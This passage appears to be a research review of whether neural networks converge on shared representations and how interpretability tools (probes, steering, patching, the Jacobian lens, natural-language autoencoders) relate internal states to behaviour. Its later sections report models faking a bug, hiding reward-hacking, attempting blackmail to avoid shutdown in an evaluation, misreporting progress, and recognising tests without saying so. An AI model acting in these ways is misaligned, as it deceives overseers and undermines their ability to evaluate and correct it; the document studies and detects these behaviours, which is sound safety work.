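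To isolate the effect of the task, Li and colleagues made 800,000 images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. They trained pairs of models on the same images and varied the labels each model learned. When one model learned to name shapes and the other digits, the fitted CKA was only 0.01. It rose to 0.33 when their labels shared one attribute, and to 0.65 when both learned shape, digit and colour. So models trained on identical data can form almost unrelated representations if their tasks differ. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the number of categories also rose, from about ten to 800, and more detailed labels may in themselves make models more alike.

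The researchers also calculated how closely overlap and CKA are related, using mutual information. The mutual information was 0.36 for shared data, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 when both increased together. These figures come from different models and datasets, so they are weak evidence that tasks matter more than data.

### Seven tasks about one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a world in which the tasks could vary while the facts stayed the same. The facts are the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, each named by a random number. The models never see the coordinates and are trained only on answers to geometric questions about the cities. The seven tasks are to find the distance between two cities (such as 865 and 4879), the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, or the perimeter of a shape, and to determine whether a city lies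 inside a shape or whether two lines cross.

Park trained small transformers on one task at a time and compared their activations. The distance task produced thread-like arrangements of cities, the angle task a smooth sheet, and the compass task separate clusters. Similarity between models trained on different tasks, measured by CKA, was as low as 0.48, excluding the line-crossing task, which models could not learn when trained on it alone. A linear probe could still read the cities' coordinates from the models trained on each of the other six tasks. Two models can therefore both contain a map, as Llama-2 seemed to when Gurnee and Tegmark probed it, and still arrange their activations quite differently.

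Training on two tasks made the models' representations more similar. CKA was above 0.84 for every comparison between models trained on different pairs of tasks, even when the pairs had no task in common. For example, a model trained on distances and triangle areas resembled one trained on perimeters and the inside-or-outside question. Runs with different random seeds also became more alike. Adding a third task increased similarity only slightly in most layers. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the representations of the cities formed a recognisable world map that was visible without a probe.

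This is the most direct evidence for the first cause that Huh and colleagues proposed. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so longer training cannot explain the result. But each task came with its own million examples, so models trained on two tasks also saw twice as many different examples. The main comparisons also all used one small architecture, so they do not show that different architectures would converge.

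Park then added Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and continued training the seven-task model on questions about them. If the model used one map for everything, learning where the new cities were through one task should have helped with all the others. Learning about them through angles did help with the other tasks, but learning about them through distances helped only with distances.

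The distance task also did harm when Park combined it with a second task, often leaving the model worse than if it had been trained on the better of the two alone. After training on combinations that included distance, probes fitted to the original cities misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much as after training on other combinations. A model that saw Atlantis from the start placed it correctly, so the location itself did not cause the error.

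Park suggests that training on distances stored the new cities in directions outside the shared map, but the evidence is a correlation and does not establish this mechanism. It does show that a model can have a clear, shared map of the cities it already knows and still fail to add new ones to it.

### What agreement between models can establish

Similar representations could come from a shared world, a shared corpus or shared biases in how networks learn, and at least two of these explanations remain possible after most comparisons. Agreement between language models is the weakest evidence for a shared world, because their training texts overlap and nearly all of them are transformers. Agreement between image and text models is stronger evidence, because pixels and words are different formats. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and those choices may explain some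 of the categories the models share.

Shuffling the captions shows whether two arrangements are related, but not whether training on the world created the relation. Two untrained networks can both place similar pictures close together because the inputs are similar. A better test would vary the world and keep everything else fixed. In Park's set-up, one could move every city to a random position and train new models on the same tasks. If the similarity between models comes from the world, models trained on the scrambled map should resemble one another more than they resemble models trained on the real map. If it comes mainly from the architecture, the choice of map should matter less.

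Two models may use their representations differently even if the representations are similar because both reflect the world. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of images and text, three directions carried 80% of its weight. A direction that controls whether a model refuses a request could account for too little of the variation to affect the score. Similarity also does not determine what a representation is about. A state that responds to horses may also respond to cows seen at dusk, and two models could share that state without it meaning "horse" in either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on such grounds that measures based on correlation need an account of the task a representation serves.

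Stitching comes closer to testing how networks use their representations, because the later layers of one network have to work with activations from another. But the trained layer between them may partly translate those activations, so a successful stitch shows that one network can use the other's information without showing that the two already stored it in the same way.

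## How internal representations affect what models do

A representation can appear in many models without affecting the output of any of them. It therefore helps to distinguish three relations between a model and a piece of information. The information is *present* if a probe can read it from the activations. The model *uses* the information if editing its representation changes the output in the way that its meaning predicts. The model can *report* the information if it can state it in words when asked.

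Models often fail to use information that they represent internally. The taxi model had a nearly complete map of Manhattan but sometimes lost track of its position, and language models that had arranged words in a grid mostly failed to apply the grid to new questions. A model can also use information that it does not report, much as a fluent typist uses the keyboard layout without being able to recite it.

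### Readable from the start, but hard to steer

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tried to find out when in training a representation becomes readable and when it begins to affect the output. The study covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, each saved at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000 of training. It uses four kinds of task. In one, for example, the model has to ignore distracting cues, and in another it has to overcome a bias learned in training. Xun measured three things:

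1. How well a linear probe reads the target property from the residual stream.
2. How well the model's own output reflects the property. The measure is the model's score for the answer token minus its highest score for any other token.
3. How much this difference changes when the probe's direction is added to the activations, compared with random directions of the same length.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The outputs improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Probes could therefore detect the property inside that model for at least 63,000 steps before its outputs reached an AUROC of 0.9.

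Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. Four of the other five came in the first 2,000 steps and pushed the answer the wrong way. The fifth, a positive effect in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 comparisons would fall outside the two-standard-deviation range by chance.

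The paper's subtitle, that representations "become readable before they become causal", goes further than the results. Steering had no lasting effect at any checkpoint, including the last, so there is no lag to measure. Xun preregistered two hypotheses, about how the onset depends on model size and on training time, and both tests were inconclusive. A replication with two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern more weakly.

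Xun's explanation is that the model writes the property ever more strongly along a direction that later layers increasingly ignore. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. But the standard edit had a fixed length of 1, so it was 26 times the typical size at the start and less than half of it at the end. The early edits may have backfired because they were so large. (Xun reports that other strengths made no difference where steering had no effect.)

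The probes also used logistic regression, and Marks and Tegmark had found that directions found this way can affect a model's answers much less than difference-of-means directions that classify about as well. The outputs of several models did come to reflect the property, so information about it must have reached the outputs somehow. Xun's results are good evidence that a probe can be accurate without providing a way to control the model, but weaker evidence that the model does not use the property.

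### An edit that creates its own effect

In activation patching, a common intervention, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, the copied part seems to contain the information that distinguishes the prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows how this inference can fail when researchers copy only the component along one direction.

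Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for both prompts, although changing it would affect later layers. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and copying the whole activation from A to B does not change the output.

Now suppose a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal **v** = (1, 1)/√2 from A's activation to B's. This component is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the edit adds √2**v** = (1, 1) to B's activation, which becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the edit turns on the second unit, activating a pathway that is inactive on both original prompts. The researcher would mistakenly conclude that the network uses **v** to tell the prompts apart.

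Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary, and the model finds it partly by tracking the position of the repeated name. The researchers searched for the direction along which patching had the largest effect, once in the neurons of one layer and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

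| What the researchers copied | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that later computations cannot read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Comparing the rows tests for the illusion. If the network uses the direction, the effect should remain when the unreadable part is removed, and copying the whole activation should also work. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests, and the one in the neurons fails both.

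In a larger GPT-2 model, the search also found directions that changed the model's factual claims, such as which city it named as a landmark's location, but the effect disappeared under the same checks. In the task with names, the search could find an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, because all information from earlier layers has to pass through it but can bypass the neurons of any one layer. They also suggest that the illusion is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The edits to Othello-GPT, the taxi model and the truth directions are less prone to the illusion, because they were made in the residual stream, along directions that came from probes or averages rather than from a search for the largest effect.

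### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Editing activations can show whether a model uses a representation for a task it already performs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a model uses when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of the positions of its sun and planets. On new solar systems, the model's predictions of the next position had an *R*² above 0.9999.

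Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, from their geometry. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To see whether the transformer had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

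The researchers also trained the model to predict the size of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When the researchers instead trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law for every sample.

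Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the formulas are hardly laws. Three of the five leave out distance and can vary by less than a factor of two, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 is between 0.54 and 1. The program seems to have found very little pattern to fit. This supports the claim that the transformer lacked Newton's law, but not that it had several other laws.

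The size of the force is also hard to predict from positions alone, because a light planet's orbit barely depends on its mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The failure in our own solar system is more telling, because the transformer had seen some of the true forces there. An earlier network had recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) focuses on why the transformer failed, which had remained unclear.

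### Testing how a model generalises

The force experiment is one case of a more general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when a few examples leave many possibilities open. For a world with a finite number of states, such as the boards in Othello, the test works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
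2. Train the model further on a small set of inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, and repeat this many times.

If a model generalises by Othello board, it should give the same prediction, under every labelling, to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. It should often give different predictions to lists that lead to different boards. The test scores these two tendencies separately, since a model that always predicted 0 would do perfectly on the first. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

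A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating lists of moves that lead to the same board alike, compared with 0.708 for a transformer that had no training on Othello before the test. It scored 0.624 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.843 for the other transformer. Learning to predict moves therefore had not made it more likely to generalise by board. The models tended to group boards with the same legal moves. One model, when trained to output the whole board, often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct.

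This test can help show which description of the world guides a model when it learns something new. A probe's accuracy does not show this, because the probe may be able to read several different descriptions from the same activations. The test also depends only on whether two inputs lead to the same state, so it gives the same result whether researchers label discs "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". The choice of labels misled researchers in the first study of Othello-GPT.

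But a model with a poor score may still represent the state. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves as predicted, so the network used that representation for the task it was trained on. A model can do so and still rely on something simpler when it has to learn arbitrary labels from a few examples. The scores are still useful in practice, because models that did better on the test also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which player had more discs.

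### Steering along a curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft et al., 2026) reports a much closer relation between internal structure and behaviour. It treats a model's representations of related concepts as points on a curved surface, or manifold, and does the same for the output probabilities those representations produce. Distances along the two surfaces matched, and moving the activations along the first surface changed the model's behaviour smoothly and coherently.

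Language models represent the months of the year in a circle. A straight line from January to July runs through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months, while a path around the circle goes through the months in between. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering, which adds a straight vector, is often brittle or incoherent because it takes activations off such curves.

Wurgaft and colleagues' results are compatible with the orbit study by Vafa and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. The first compared a model's representations with its own outputs, while the second compared a model's generalisation with the structure of the world. A transformer's representations could match its predictions of planetary positions perfectly without containing anything that corresponds to force. Wurgaft and colleagues did not study where the shared geometry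 comes from, though they think it may reflect the structure of the concepts.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic has studied its own deployed models with a method that starts from what a model might say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It turns an activation into a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For one layer, the method has four steps:

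1. Run a prompt through the model and calculate how a tiny change to the activation **h** at one token would change the final layer's activations at that token and at every later one. The resulting table of slopes is called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over token positions and over 1,000 prompts from text resembling the model's training data. This gives one matrix, *J*.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by *J* and rescale the result. Then multiply by *W*, the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary.
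4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

Averaging over prompts separates a representation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one prompt. Suppose that moving an activation in some direction raises the score of "spider" with a slope of 0.4 in each of 100 prompts. It also raises the score of "8" with a slope of 2, but only in the one prompt that asks about legs. The average slope is 0.4 for "spider" and 0.02 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

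This gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. The directions depend on the prompts used to extract them as well as on the model's weights, since different prompts would give different averages. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main results did not change when they varied the number of prompts, but adding more prompts of the same kind cannot show whether the results would hold for a different kind of text.

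*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why the average slope comes close to the best linear readout, and how far it can deviate when the activations do not follow a normal distribution. For example, if a system turns *x* into *x*³ and *x* has a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting straight line are both 3. Changing only the data, so that *x* is always 1 or −1, leaves the average slope at 3 but lowers the slope of the best line to 1.

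### A small set of representations for report and reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether the lens finds what a model can report. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. They then swapped the activation's components along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

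To test whether these directions have a special role, they computed a vector for each concept without using the lens and split it into two parts. One part was a combination of 16 lens directions and accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

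The lens also revealed reasoning steps that the model never wrote down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. Swapping the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

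A model can also use one representation to answer several kinds of question. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, however, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, which were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

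In an experiment with passages in different languages, the lens found a representation of the passage's language in every task, but only some tasks depended on it. For a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates across tasks. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model reported that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

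Information can also guide behaviour without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but not where the model broke its lines.

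The researchers then removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. The model still did almost as well on multiple-choice knowledge tests and at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model has a small set of representations that it can report and use for flexible reasoning, alongside much more processing that does not depend on them. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this small set to the small part of brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with. The researchers take no position on whether the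 models have subjective experience. Invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication of some of the findings, using a model with public weights.

There is strong evidence that models use these representations, but it is harder to show that the representations are special. The method selects directions because they affect outputs, so an edit along them should do more than an equally large edit elsewhere. A further control, which used questions with an unstated middle step, helps address this objection. Swapping the part of a concept that lies outside the lens directions changed the answer 28% of the time, but only 6% of the time when the researchers held the relevant lens components at their original values, so most of the effect had passed through the lens directions.

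The lens can also miss things. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether this reflects the model or a limitation of the method.

### Emotion representations

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 along its emotion representations also changed its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues cite Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character or the assistant. This suggests that the encoding is stable across contexts. It also means that an active "fear" direction does not show whose fear the model is representing, let alone that the model feels anything.

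The Jacobian lens gave two related examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan. In the other, a prompt told a model that its last choice had made it happy or sad and asked whether to repeat the choice or switch. The lens showed words for repeating after "happy" and words for switching after "sad". When the researchers exchanged the representations of repeating and switching, the model's choice reversed in both cases. The edit changed the model's plan but not the emotion, so the plan is a step between the stated emotion and the choice.

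### Turning activations into sentences

A list of single words cannot show how concepts are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces whole paragraphs. It uses two further language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation **h**. Training reduces the squared error,

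‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

This error can be low even if the descriptions are unreadable or false. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbaliser began by writing ordinary English. After full training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this percentage only slightly, so the two models had probably not developed a hidden code.

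The descriptions still contain many false statements. One named a historical source that the text did not mention, though the text was about Korean historical records. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The share of false claims did not fall as training continued.

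Researchers can also use the descriptions to change the model's behavior. In one test, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations made odd answers much more common. The description therefore captured something that influenced the model's choice.

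### Unstated beliefs about being tested

During an audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. A model may behave better when it treats a situation as a test. In one scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

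To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader check each token's description. They flagged a response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations.

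Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the rate of flagged responses, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations they tried.

These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the rate does not measure how confident the model was. Each response gives the method 50 chances to raise a false alarm, so a false alarm on one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. The method can also miss cases. In the blackmail evaluation, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged.

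Gurnee and colleagues tested more directly how Sonnet 4.5's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In a version of the blackmail scenario, they removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number that attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13. In most of the remaining cases the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its refusals depended only partly on recognising the test.

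### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

If a representation belongs to the model and the model uses it, reading it should help predict what the model will do on untested inputs. Some evidence suggests that it can. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, this inference appeared in the descriptions before the word appeared in the conversation. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

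Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that, if a model reasons with representations of things it could say, teaching it to say something when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to discuss ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task with a question about them. They tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 is fully dishonest, training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but did not change the original model's score. On a second test, which measured deception, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and the same kind of removal raised it to only 0.23.

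Internal readings can also reveal a trained tendency when the prompt does not trigger it. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens readings even for simple arithmetic questions, but never in those of a comparison model. These words were easy to choose because the researchers already knew what the model was hiding.

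In a harder test, the researchers gave an automated auditor no such clue. With the activation descriptions, it could identify the cause of the same kind of hidden behaviour in another model without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. The result depended on which layer the descriptions came from, however. Those from a later layer mentioned some of the biases but never the grading system.

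Internal readings have predicted individual responses much less reliably. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether readings taken just before a model's response could predict when it would produce a marker that the researchers had trained it to use. With the word list from Anthropic's study, the Jacobian lens had a median AUROC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely above chance. A longer list raised it to 0.717. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632.

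The longer list's results also varied widely with the test data. Its AUROC was 0.821 on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots, but 0.516 on a benchmark called Triggers, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Testing only on ordinary conversations would have given good reason to trust the method.
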